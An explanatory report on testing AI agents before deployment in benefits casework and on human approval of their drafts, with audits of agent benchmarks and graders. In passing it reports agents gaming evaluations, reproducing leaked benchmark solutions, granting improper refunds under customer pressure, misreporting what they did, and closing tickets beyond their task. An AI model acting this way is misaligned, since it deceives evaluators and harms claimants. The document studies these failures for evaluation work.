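# Testing AI agents before deployment and human approval of what they produce

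## What is tested, what is approved, and by whom

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a command line. Language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments have begun using agents and simpler AI systems for casework. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that drafts appeal rulings for a state referee to sign. Michigan officials used an AI tool to review 17,500 food-assistance cases in three months, before the payments went out, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

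An institution that deploys an AI agent usually tests it before it handles real cases and has a person approve its output. Neither safeguard is universal. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems to scan benefit applications for mistakes. The ACLU of Michigan, a civil-liberties organisation, wrote to ask the state what evidence it had that its tool works. One can also ask for evidence that the safeguards work, including how well tests predict what an agent will do in use and how many of its errors the person approving its output finds.

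### How an agent differs from a chatbot and a risk score

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a progression from risk scores to chatbots to agents. A risk score is a single number, such as the estimated probability that a claim is fraudulent, so the official who receives it has one thing to judge. A chatbot's text is harder to check because there is often no single correct answer to compare it with, but it changes nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent carries out a string of actions without a person directing each one, and it produces intermediate steps faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

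The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* illustrates four levels of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the second level, it drafts an invitation for approval. At the third, it books the meeting itself and notifies the user. At the highest, it monitors changes in people's availability and rebooks within set limits.

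An agent's steps build on one another, so an early mistake carries into later steps. An agent also changes the state of other systems, and what it reports can differ from what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight; what counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. The same agent may also act differently when run again with the same input, so one success is weak evidence that it will succeed the next time.

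An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A test of an agent covers both together. An agency that swaps the model, rewrites the instructions or connects another database has in effect a different agent, and should not assume that its earlier test results still hold.

There is no settled definition of agentic AI. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves the term for systems of several coordinated agents, a distinction many people ignore. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, found no consensus and favors asking what functions a system can perform over asking whether it is agentic.

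### One claim among 100,000

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year. An agent reads each file, queries records and drafts a decision, and an officer signs it. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes a similar process in Nevada, where a tool takes in the transcript of an appeal hearing, compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then verifies the recommendation.

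Suppose a woman whose employer cut her hours in April applies to the invented agency for an income-tested allowance. The agent opens her file and extracts the relevant facts. It queries the wage register for her earnings, looks up the income limit, compares the two, writes a decision letter with reasons, and saves the letter as a draft in the case system. An officer then opens and reads the draft, and the decision takes effect only once the officer signs it.

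Any of the agent's steps can go wrong. The register may hold two people with her name, and the agent may use the other person's wages. It may apply last year's income limit. It may write that she failed to answer a letter that the agency never sent. Saving the draft may also trigger something nobody asked for, such as closing her file and stopping a payment she already receives. The Canadian guide describes this last kind of failure, in which an agent meant only to draft replies starts closing service tickets because certain reply actions in the ticketing system mark a ticket as resolved.

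| Error | How a test could expose it | What the officer would have to do to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record: another person's wages | Include files of people with near-identical names | Open the register entry and compare dates of birth |
| Wrong rule: last year's income limit | Include claims from just after a rule change | Know the current limit, or look it up |
| Invented fact: a letter nobody sent | Compare each statement in the draft with the file | Search the correspondence log |
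| Harmful side action: a stopped payment | Inspect the case system after the run, not only the draft | Look outside the draft, at the log of the agent's actions |

The wrong wages are probably the hardest of these errors for the officer to catch, because the letter is fluent, its sums add up and it applies the right rule. The only sign of the error is in a record that the letter does not show.

Small failure rates add up over the steps. If each of the agent's six steps is correct 98 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, then 0.98⁶, or about 89 percent, of drafts are free of error, which leaves about 11,400 faulty drafts a year. That figure is plausible, since Nevada's contract with Google requires a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers, though the state wants the true rate to be somewhat higher. At 90 percent, the invented agency's officers would have 10,000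 wrong drafts to find each year.

Offices without AI make mistakes too. In *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, Blake gives a national payment error rate of 10.62 percent for American food assistance in fiscal year 2025, most of it unintentional. That rate measures overpayments and underpayments rather than decisions, so it isn't directly comparable with Nevada's 90 percent. Still, the fair comparison for an agent is the office's performance before it used AI, and few offices know their own error rate per decision.

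A spokesperson for the Nevada agency told The Nevada Independent that human review can add 10 to 30 minutes to a case. For 100,000 claims a year, that is about 17,000 to 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of 10 to 31 officers at 1,600 hours each. Five officers would have just under five minutes for each draft.

### What the tests are for

Pre-deployment evaluation means any test someone runs on an agent before it handles real cases, to decide whether and how to use it. People run these tests for different purposes, and a good result for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

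Some tests measure ability. Anthropic advises developers to fill these with tasks the agent struggles with, so that early scores are low and leave room to improve. Many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an environment and a scoring rule, measure ability so that developers can compare agents. Whether the tasks and scoring measure what they should is a separate problem, called task and outcome validity. An agent's error rate in real work can differ from its error rate on the test. An agent that scores 40 percent on deliberately hard tasks may get fewer than 60 percent of benefit claims wrong, and one that scores 95 percent may get more than 5 percent wrong.

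To estimate how often the agent errs, the agency needs to test it on ordinary cases, in roughly the mix in which they arrive, with a trustworthy answer for each. Nevada's officials took a similar approach, running their tool on old appeals. They found that it sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The department's director says his staff have fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

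A trial on a sample of old files can easily miss rare but serious harm. If the agent wrongly stops an existing payment once in every 10,000 claims, the agency would see this about ten times a year, but a trial on 500 old files would have only a 5 percent chance of showing it even once. Testers therefore deliberately try inputs that might cause such failures. The Government of Canada tells departments to try realistic edge cases and worst-case inputs, including hostile ones, such as a document with hidden instructions to the agent. These tests can prove that a danger exists but can't measure how often it will occur, and they may find nothing only because nobody thought of the right input.

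Developers test their own models and also bring in outsiders. OpenAI, for example, lists independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. These outsiders depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, often for a short time, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing advanced models, wrote in an early account of its work that independent evaluations give only a snapshot, and that the science was too young for them to certify a system as safe. Such tests mostly cover the model and dangers like cyberattacks. None of them include the benefits agency's wage register, income limits or case system, so the agency or its supplier would have to test the agent with those.

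### What the approval is for

Here, "human in the loop" means that an output or action takes effect only after a person has approved it. Mitchell and colleagues also use the phrase for people who give feedback or label data. They trace it to several older traditions: the operator in aviation who must prevent harm, the officer who must authorise an autonomous weapon, and the annotator whose responses train a model. Writers on oversight switch between these meanings, which is one reason "there is a human in the loop" can describe very different amounts of checking.

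Nevada has chosen the strictest form of human approval, in which a person must approve every output. This is supposed to make the rulings accurate, because someone looks at each one, and to make an official responsible for them, because someone signs.

Other agencies have people approve only selected outputs. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department now lets machines adjudicate some claims so that staff can concentrate on the ones that need judgment. The Canadian guide likewise proposes that an agent pass ambiguous or borderline files to a person, which is called escalation. This saves a great deal of time, but accuracy then depends on how well the files are sorted. If the invented agency's officers see 20,000 claims and the other 80,000 are processed without review, the claim with the wrong woman's wages is likely to be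 among the 80,000, because nothing about it looks borderline.

A person may instead supervise the agent and have the power to stop it. The Government of Canada wants a "kill switch" outside the agent, and the *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adds rollback, a return to the last known safe state. This kind of supervision suits errors that come in bursts. An official who sees 300 payments stop within an hour can halt the agent and restore the payments, but a single wrong refusal will not show up on any monitor.

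Review on appeal comes last, after the decision has taken effect, and covers only people who object. Its large advantage is that the claimant knows what she earned, which the officer could not see from the letter. To use that knowledge, she needs to learn why she was refused and find a person who will listen. In Nevada, the tool is used at the appeal stage itself. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, complains that claimants cannot opt out and may not know that AI is involved.

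Approval can serve accuracy, accountability, or the citizen's interest in having a person to whom she can object, and it can serve one of these without the others. The Australian addendum would have agencies make a human accountable even for decisions that agents reach autonomously. An officer's signature does this even when she has read nothing. A recent California law on dismissals, summarised in National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use*, requires both a human in the loop and, where the employer relied mainly on an automated system, a human contact for questions. The contact is useful to the employee whether or not the reviewer caught any errors. Evidence that reviewers miss most errors would count heavily against approval as a means to accuracy, but much less against a right of appeal. It would also make accountability seem rather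 weak, since the officer would be answering for errors that she had five minutes to find.

### How the two safeguards depend on each other

Tests protect claimants only if results on test tasks carry over to real cases. Researchers call this predictive validity. Tabassi and colleagues list it among the problems that still need research, and write that strong performance in the laboratory does not guarantee dependable behaviour in practice. Approval makes decisions more accurate only if the approver notices errors. A computer scientist whom The Nevada Independent consulted worried that reviewers could trust the tool's decision too much. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine, even when other available information contradicts it, automation bias.

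These assumptions are more worrying because human approval is often meant to catch whatever the tests missed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must oversee agents while they run, because designers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list all the action sequences in advance, and thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can pay. They also argue that checking outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors, and that long use of such systems wears down the skills a good overseer needs. If they are right about both testing and oversight, the tests leave a real gap and human approval is a weak way to fill it.

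If the invented agency has 10,000 wrong drafts a year, officers who catch 80 percent of them let 2,000 wrong decisions through, and officers who catch 30 percent let 7,000 through. If the tests underestimated the errors and 15,000 drafts are wrong, 10,500 claimants get a wrong decision at a catch rate of 30 percent. That is more than the 10,000 the agency would expect from the tests if no officer checked the drafts.

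The errors that tests miss may also be the ones that human reviewers miss. Developers fix the errors that tests expose, as Nevada's did, so the errors that reach the officer will tend to be hard to see. The tests may also use reviewers' judgments as their standard of correctness. Nevada's 90 percent is the rate at which state workers judged the decision correct. If those workers had the tool's ruling in front of them when they judged it, every error they overlooked counted as a success, and referees are likely to overlook the same errors when they sign.

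## How agent benchmarks are built and what audits of them found

A benchmark for a chatbot can be a list of questions with an answer key, but a benchmark for agents also needs an environment for the agent to act in. Its developers have to simulate a workplace, such as an airline or benefits office, fill it with records, write tasks with a known correct outcome, and write a procedure for checking whether the agent reached that outcome. Any of these parts can be wrong. Researchers who audited some of the most widely used benchmarks found faults in a large share of the tasks, and some of those faults changed scores by 30 points or more.

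### Building a benchmark around an airline desk

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on work close to casework. The agent works at the service desk of an airline or an online shop. When a customer wants to change a flight or return an order, the agent has to find the right records, apply the company's written policy, and carry out the request or refuse it. The invented benefits agency gives its agent much the same job, with income limits in place of fare rules.

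The team at the company Sierra first designed the database, tools and policy by hand. They then used a language model to help fill the database with invented customers and orders. Finally, they wrote the tasks by hand and ran an agent on them to find ambiguous instructions.

The choice of tasks determines what a benchmark score measures. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Matter of TASTE* that benchmark writers usually think of a scenario and then work out which tool calls it requires, so the benchmark covers only the combinations that their scenarios happen to need. The team instead started from the tool calls, sampled sequences that differed widely from one another, and had a language model write tasks around them for a successor of τ-bench. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 on the existing tasks and between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new ones. Coverage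 doesn't explain the whole drop, because the team also made the simulated customers vaguer and planted confusing records. Still, if an agency asks its officers to write test claims from memory, they will probably produce many with familiar problems, such as late forms, and very few with unusual ones, such as claimants who share a name.

Builders can also take tasks from work that people have already done, though much of it is unsuitable. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AGENT4SCI, a benchmark in which agents try to improve published scientific models. Its builders screened 497 candidates from one conference and kept 10.

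The environment must return to the same state before every attempt. If one run cancels a booking and the booking stays cancelled, the agent faces a different task on the next run. The agent must also have no access to the answers. The invented agency therefore needs a copy of the case system with made-up claimants, which staff can restore in full after each run. Testing on the live system could stop somebody's payment.

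The agent acts on this environment through tools, such as one that looks up a reservation and one that cancels it. In the telecom tasks of τ-bench, the customer also has tools, so the agent has to talk the customer through repairing a phone, according to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese. Some builders now deliberately include faults like those in real office software. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI developer can build a service agent for a client, and in 10 of its 53 tasks the client's software contains errors that the developer has to discover.

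A second language model plays the customer. It receives an instruction, such as "you want to cancel, and you will not accept a voucher", and improvises the conversation. This is cheap and can run thousands of times, but the simulated customer makes mistakes. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, used a model to judge 150 conversations from the original English airline tasks. The judge found critical errors by the simulated customer in 38 of them and minor errors in another 48. These counts are rough because the judge is also a model, but if they are approximately right, an agent in this test often deals with a customer who has garbled the request. In the benefits example, a simulated claimant who gives the wrong month for her pay cut could make a correct decision look wrong.

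Limits on time and money are part of the test, since an agent that runs out of either fails. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which small gains in efficiency produced large differences in accuracy, because a time limit cut the slower runs short. Zhong and colleagues allow each agent 12 hours and eight data-centre processors. For an office, the right limits are the ones the agent will have in use. If an agency will pay for only two minutes of work on a claim, a test that allows an hour is of little help.

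Running such a test is relatively inexpensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median cost of $22 for one pass through the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, or 44 cents a task, and $163 for 50 programming tasks. At the airline rate, the invented agency could run 500 test claims five times each for about $1,100. Writing the claims would cost far more. If an officer took half an hour to write each claim and an answer that colleagues would accept, all 500 would take 250 hours.

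A score of 60 percent means little without knowing how well people do on the same tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few human comparisons in this literature, a small randomised experiment in which people tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers with or without an agent's help. Those with an agent took less than half as long, and a fifth of the sessions without one reached the three-hour limit unfinished. The experiment measured how much an agent helps a person, not how its performance compares with a person's. The agency could make that comparison by giving the test claims to experienced officers who have not seen the answers. This could also reveal errors in the answer key, since a claim that every officer "fails" probably has a wrong answer.

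Finally, benchmark tasks have to stay secret, because developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which can include published benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a set of 500 programming problems drawn from public software projects. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. But outsiders cannot check secret tasks, so Zhu and other benchmark auditors want the tasks to be open, with measures against leakage, which is hard to achieve.

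Leakage into training data should be less of a concern for an agency that tests with its own case files, because those files are not on the internet. A more likely problem is that the supplier tunes the agent to the test. Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers who work against a fixed benchmark adjust the agent's instructions, tools and time limits to the failures they see there, which leaves the agent better suited to the benchmark than to the work. An agency can guard against this by keeping some test claims hidden from the supplier.

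### Graders and their mistakes

In τ-bench, a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final database. If the customer was entitled to a refund and the database shows it, the agent passes, regardless of the steps it took. For some tasks, the program also checks the agent's replies for particular text. This method is fast and gives the same result every time. Yao and colleagues caution that an agent can pass even if it ignored part of the policy.

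Other benchmarks use other graders, and each kind has characteristic errors in both directions.

| Grader | Passes bad work when | Fails good work when |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | The expected words appear among much irrelevant text | The answer is right but uses other words or another format |
| Software tests | The tests leave out the situations in which the program breaks | The tests demand a detail that the task never mentioned |
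| Final database state | Doing nothing gives the right state, or the damage lies where the program does not look | Several end states are acceptable and the key contains one |
| A model as judge | The judge credits an empty or merely plausible answer | The judge misunderstands the subject |
| Expert judgement | The expert overlooks a fault | The expert applies a stricter standard than the task states |

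Comparing final states has a weakness for a benefits agency, because it can penalize a clerical slip as heavily as a wrong decision. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 support tasks, 101 of them from a car insurer. A run passes only if the final records match the answer key, so an agent that makes the correct decision but enters a nonstandard value in some field fails, just as it would if it denied a valid claim.

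The comparison also misses anything that does not show up in the records. If the agent rightly refuses a claim but invents a fact in the letter, the run passes because the database correctly records the refusal. If the agent also stops a payment by accident, the program detects the error only if it compares the whole database, including the parts that should not have changed. τ-bench can check individual actions and messages as well as the final state, but Keren and colleagues note that in practice the main score for most tasks excludes the action and message checks.

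Letters and memos have no single correct form, so a person or an automatic grader has to judge them. In APEX-Agents, a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting, an automatic grader passes or fails each document against a list of criteria that the agent does not see. How well such a grader works depends on the field, and builders can find out only by comparing its grades with those of experts.

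Experts notice faults that programs miss, but they are slower, more expensive and still fallible. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the people who maintain software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems. But when OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified, three experienced engineers independently reviewed every problem to remove the unfair ones, and a later audit still found dozens of unfair problems.

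### What the checklist study found

A score measures an ability only if two conditions hold, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call task validity and outcome validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. If a test claim is meant to check whether an agent can read the wage register, but the agent can decide the claim correctly without opening it, the test lacks task validity. If the grader marks a correct refusal as a failure because of its reason code, the test lacks outcome validity.

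Zhu and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks that large AI companies use or that won awards at academic conferences. They compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from this survey, earlier reports of problems and their own experience. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and the quality of reporting. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks, which they chose for popularity and to cover the range of abilities and graders. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity. All ten fell short in reporting, and eight included no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design.

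Zhu and colleagues' best-known example comes from τ-bench. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible because the customer wants to change a ticket that the policy forbids changing. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the unchanged one. Impossible tasks make up 38 percent of the airline set, so an agent that returned empty responses scored 38 percent, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 35 percent. In the retail set, only 6 percent of tasks are impossible. Zhu and colleagues classify the flaw as a problem of task validity in one place and as a weakness of the outcome check in another. Both descriptions fit, since an agent can pass without reading the policy and the grader can't distinguish a refusal from an empty response.

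A benefits agency could easily build the same flaw into its own test. If 40 of every 100 test claims should end with no change to the claimant's payment, and the grader checks only payments, a program that does nothing scores 40 percent. The easiest safeguard is to run such a program and publish its score beside the others.

The other errors vary a great deal in size.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Flaw | Effect on scores |
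|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics processors | Tests vary too few properties of the input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Grader accepts irrelevant or empty answers; nobody validated the model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 percent too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Adding features to software | Agents are not isolated from the tests | 100 percent possible with no task solved |
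| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operating a computer | Live websites changed after release | 28 points too low for one agent |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known flaws in web applications | Grader credits attacks that did not succeed | 33 points too high before repair |

Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to repair CVE-Bench while it was still in development. One faulty check had raised scores by 32.5 percent. They also noticed that agents passed one type of attack suspiciously often, and closing the shortcut that allowed this lowered success rates by 10 percent.

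Some of these figures are upper limits on how much scores are inflated. A worthless agent could score 38 percent in τ-bench, but a good agent earns those same points legitimately by looking up the fare rules and refusing politely. A real agent's score is too high only by the share of impossible tasks it passed by accident, which can't be determined from the score alone, so subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would not correct the error. Correcting a score for grader errors requires knowing how often the grader errs in each direction.

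The ten benchmarks were popular ones with public code, so the seven-out-of-ten result isn't a rate for benchmarks in general. If anything, that makes the result more worrying, because companies cited these tests when they announced new models.

### OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks

Software engineering has the most heavily used agent benchmarks, and OpenAI audited two of them in 2026. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real projects. Each consists of a report of a bug or missing feature, the code before the original programmer's fix, and the tests that accompanied that fix. The agent is given the report and the code but not the tests, and it passes if all the tests pass after its change.

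By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or the description in 59.4 percent of those 138 problems.

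Most of the faulty tests were too strict. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imports a function by a name that isn't in the description, so most correct solutions fail immediately. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check for three because the original programmer fixed three at the same time. An office that used old decisions as its answer key could repeat both mistakes. For example, it could mark a sound refusal wrong because it doesn't cite the same paragraph the officer cited in 2019.

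The 59.4 percent figure is a share of the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because models had failed them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the 500 in the benchmark. Selecting problems this way helps find tests that reject correct work but tends to miss tests that accept incorrect work, since a problem with lax tests will usually look solved. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which agents passed the tests for 5.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution.

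An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6 percent, not far above the best result at the time, so the slowdown in progress may have been due more to the benchmark than to the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it was in a model's training data. The company stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

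OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those 286 were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1 percent.

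The engineers found more faults than the machine-assisted review did. The gap was widest for tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the machine-assisted review. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts would miss any faults there that the filter could not detect.

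An outside check on OpenAI's audit is useful because OpenAI's own models compete on these benchmarks and score lower when tests reject correct answers. A reader who replied to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had audited the full set and found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two audits seem broadly compatible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied existing solutions instead of working out their own.

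### Reading what the agent did

The audits described so far examined the benchmarks themselves. Auditors can also read the logs of the agents being tested. An agent's log contains the instructions it received, every tool call and its result, often the model's reasoning, and the final submission with its grade. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has studied the logs, and they studied those of 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench.

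The researchers began with tasks that hardly any agent passed and tasks that better agents failed more often than weaker ones, which suggests that something other than ability determines the result. Language models then used each log, the instructions and the answer key to judge whether the run deserved to pass, without seeing the grade. The researchers checked every suspicious task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading was wrong.

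Without those 25 tasks, the agents' average pass^5, the probability of succeeding on the same task in all five attempts, rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been under 2 percent. Removing tasks that every agent fails will always raise scores, so the removal is justified only if each task really has a fault. Kirgis and colleagues have some support here, since another team had independently reported many of the same tasks. Keren and colleagues mention that a revised version, τ-bench Verified, corrected dozens of invalid tasks, but *J-tau* finds that it still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer.

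So scoring on the same 50 tasks gave points to an agent that did nothing and withheld them from agents that did the right thing. These errors don't usefully cancel out, because they affect different tasks and different agents.

In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is instructed to press for an exception to the rules. Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to count how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which repairing the answer key would not have shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo have about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. An agency that compared only their scores would see no reason to prefer either, and would discover the difference only after deployment, when claimants pressed for exceptions.

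One objection is that log analysis only makes up for careless benchmark design, and that the effort should go into better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut as agents become more capable. A study by Zhong and colleagues partly supports both views. In a pilot on 12 scientific tasks with the original researchers' files, agents seriously gamed the evaluation on 5, raising their reported scores without a real improvement. Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt the tasks, kept the test data away from the agents, and had separate agents score and audit every run. The auditors flagged nothing. They had caught all the known cases from the pilot, so they probably didn't just miss gaming in the new runs. The improvement came mostly from better design, but Zhong and colleagues learned what to redesign by reading the pilot runs.

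How an agent succeeds on a benchmark seems to matter, despite the objection that only results count, because the test exists to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. A shortcut that depends on an accident of the test environment will not be available in deployment. A more practical worry is that using models to read the logs replaces the grader's errors with the models' own. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behaviour in a finished log is easier than carrying out the task, and they recommend checking the model's labels against human ones on logs that were not used to write its instructions.

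Some benchmark faults are found only when agents are good enough to reach them. CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. By 2026 the best agents had nearly perfect scores. Researchers normally retire a benchmark at that point, but Nadgir and colleagues read the logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Earlier agents had seldom got far enough to encounter either. After the researchers fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, the best agent scored 100 percent and the next four scored 97.4 percent. The faults therefore made almost no difference to the conclusion that the leading agents could do the tasks.

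Agents still differed in other respects on the repaired benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent in one scaffold and 51.3 percent in another, at the same setting. A supplier that quotes the benchmark score of the model inside its product therefore tells the agency rather little about the product. Nadgir and colleagues also had five agents state their confidence after each run. The agents were right 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and none seemed to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones better than chance. An agency that wants its agent to pass doubtful claims to an officer would have to check that the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

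### Can a flawed benchmark still rank agents correctly?

An agency choosing between two suppliers may care only about which one's agent is better. If a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, agents with true success rates of 90 and 80 percent will score 67.5 and 60 percent, which is far too low for both but still ranks them correctly.

Ndzomga's study is the best evidence that agents' rankings are more predictable than their scores. It covers eight benchmarks, including the airline tasks of τ-bench, and tests how well an agent's results on some of the tasks predict its results on all of them. The conditions became increasingly difficult, and included predicting results for agents whose scaffold had not been used to select the tasks. The correlation between predicted and actual rank stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 means identical order. Even in the worst condition, the predictions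 put about 90 percent of all pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of scores got much worse. The share of the variation in scores that they explained fell from 90 percent to 54 percent, and on one web-browsing benchmark they were less accurate than guessing the average.

Tasks that almost all agents pass, or almost all fail, do little to distinguish agents, so Ndzomga proposes running only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents passed. This cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and keeps the ranking of agents largely intact.

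Ndzomga's result does not show that flawed benchmarks rank agents correctly, because it compares part of a benchmark with the whole of the same benchmark, including the faulty tasks. If a grader gives higher scores to agents that say little, it will do so in both versions, and the two rankings will agree despite the bias. A direct test would compare rankings before and after an audit removes the bad tasks.

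The evidence on whether these faults change the ranking of agents is mixed. Nearly every agent scored close to zero on the faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed, and a fault like that lowers all scores without changing the order much. But some of the tasks they found suspicious were ones that better agents failed more often, and those do push the ranking the wrong way. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an agent that did nothing ranked above one built on GPT-4o. They also report that inadequate tests made 24 percent of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect. According to *J-tau*, the way τ-bench combines its results makes some models, but not others, look better than they are. Leaked tasks are probably the worst case, because they give an advantage to whichever developer happened to train on them.

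Rankings therefore seem fairly reliable when a benchmark's fault affects all agents equally, and unreliable when it rewards something only some agents do. Telling which is the case usually requires an audit. Finding out how well a ranking holds up on new tasks requires comparing results across tests and with real use.

An agency needs to know an agent's error rate as well as its rank among other agents. An agent that errs in 30 percent of claims leaves officers three times as many wrong drafts to find as one that errs in 10 percent. The better of two agents may still err too often for the agency to use. The agency also needs the error rate to decide how many officers to assign to checking.

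### How close the benchmarks come to public casework

None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed covers decisions by a public authority. Most test programming, security or the use of computers and websites. Yao and colleagues say their approach could extend to medicine, tax and law, and the newer commercial benchmarks have begun to cover similar fields. ThinkingBox-Bench includes support requests at a car insurer, and APEX-Agents includes 160 legal tasks. A benefits agency could copy the method of these benchmarks but not use their scores, because the tasks do not include the agency's rules or registers.

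Suppose the invented agency builds its own benchmark of 400 test claims and asks officers to audit it. They find 60 wrong answers in the key, most of them because the income limit changed after somebody wrote the claim. The agency now knows that its agent's score was wrong, and it can correct the key and rerun the test. The new result will be trustworthy for those 400 claims, but a language model played the claimants, and they mostly gave up when the agent refused them. Real claimants will argue and send photographs of payslips. The agency can learn how its agent handles them only by comparing the test results with the agent's results on real claims.

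## How to measure an agent's error rate

An agent's error rate is the share of cases, from a stated population, in which its output is wrong by a stated standard. If an agency tests its agent on 500 claims and finds 50 wrong drafts, the rate on those claims is 10 percent. The agency wants to know the rate on the 100,000 claims it will receive in a year. That rate may differ because the 500 claims were unusually easy or hard by chance, because the agent would have acted differently on another run, or because the grader made mistakes. The agency can use statistics to estimate the size of each of these effects, but not to determine whether live claims will resemble the ones in the test.

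### What to settle before counting

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. For the benefits agency, describing the operating conditions mostly means stating which claims the error rate covers. An agent that errs in 4 percent of complete files may do far worse when payslips are missing, and a sample from a single month may contain no claims from just after a change in the income limit. The safest sample is drawn at random from a whole year of claims, including untidy files.

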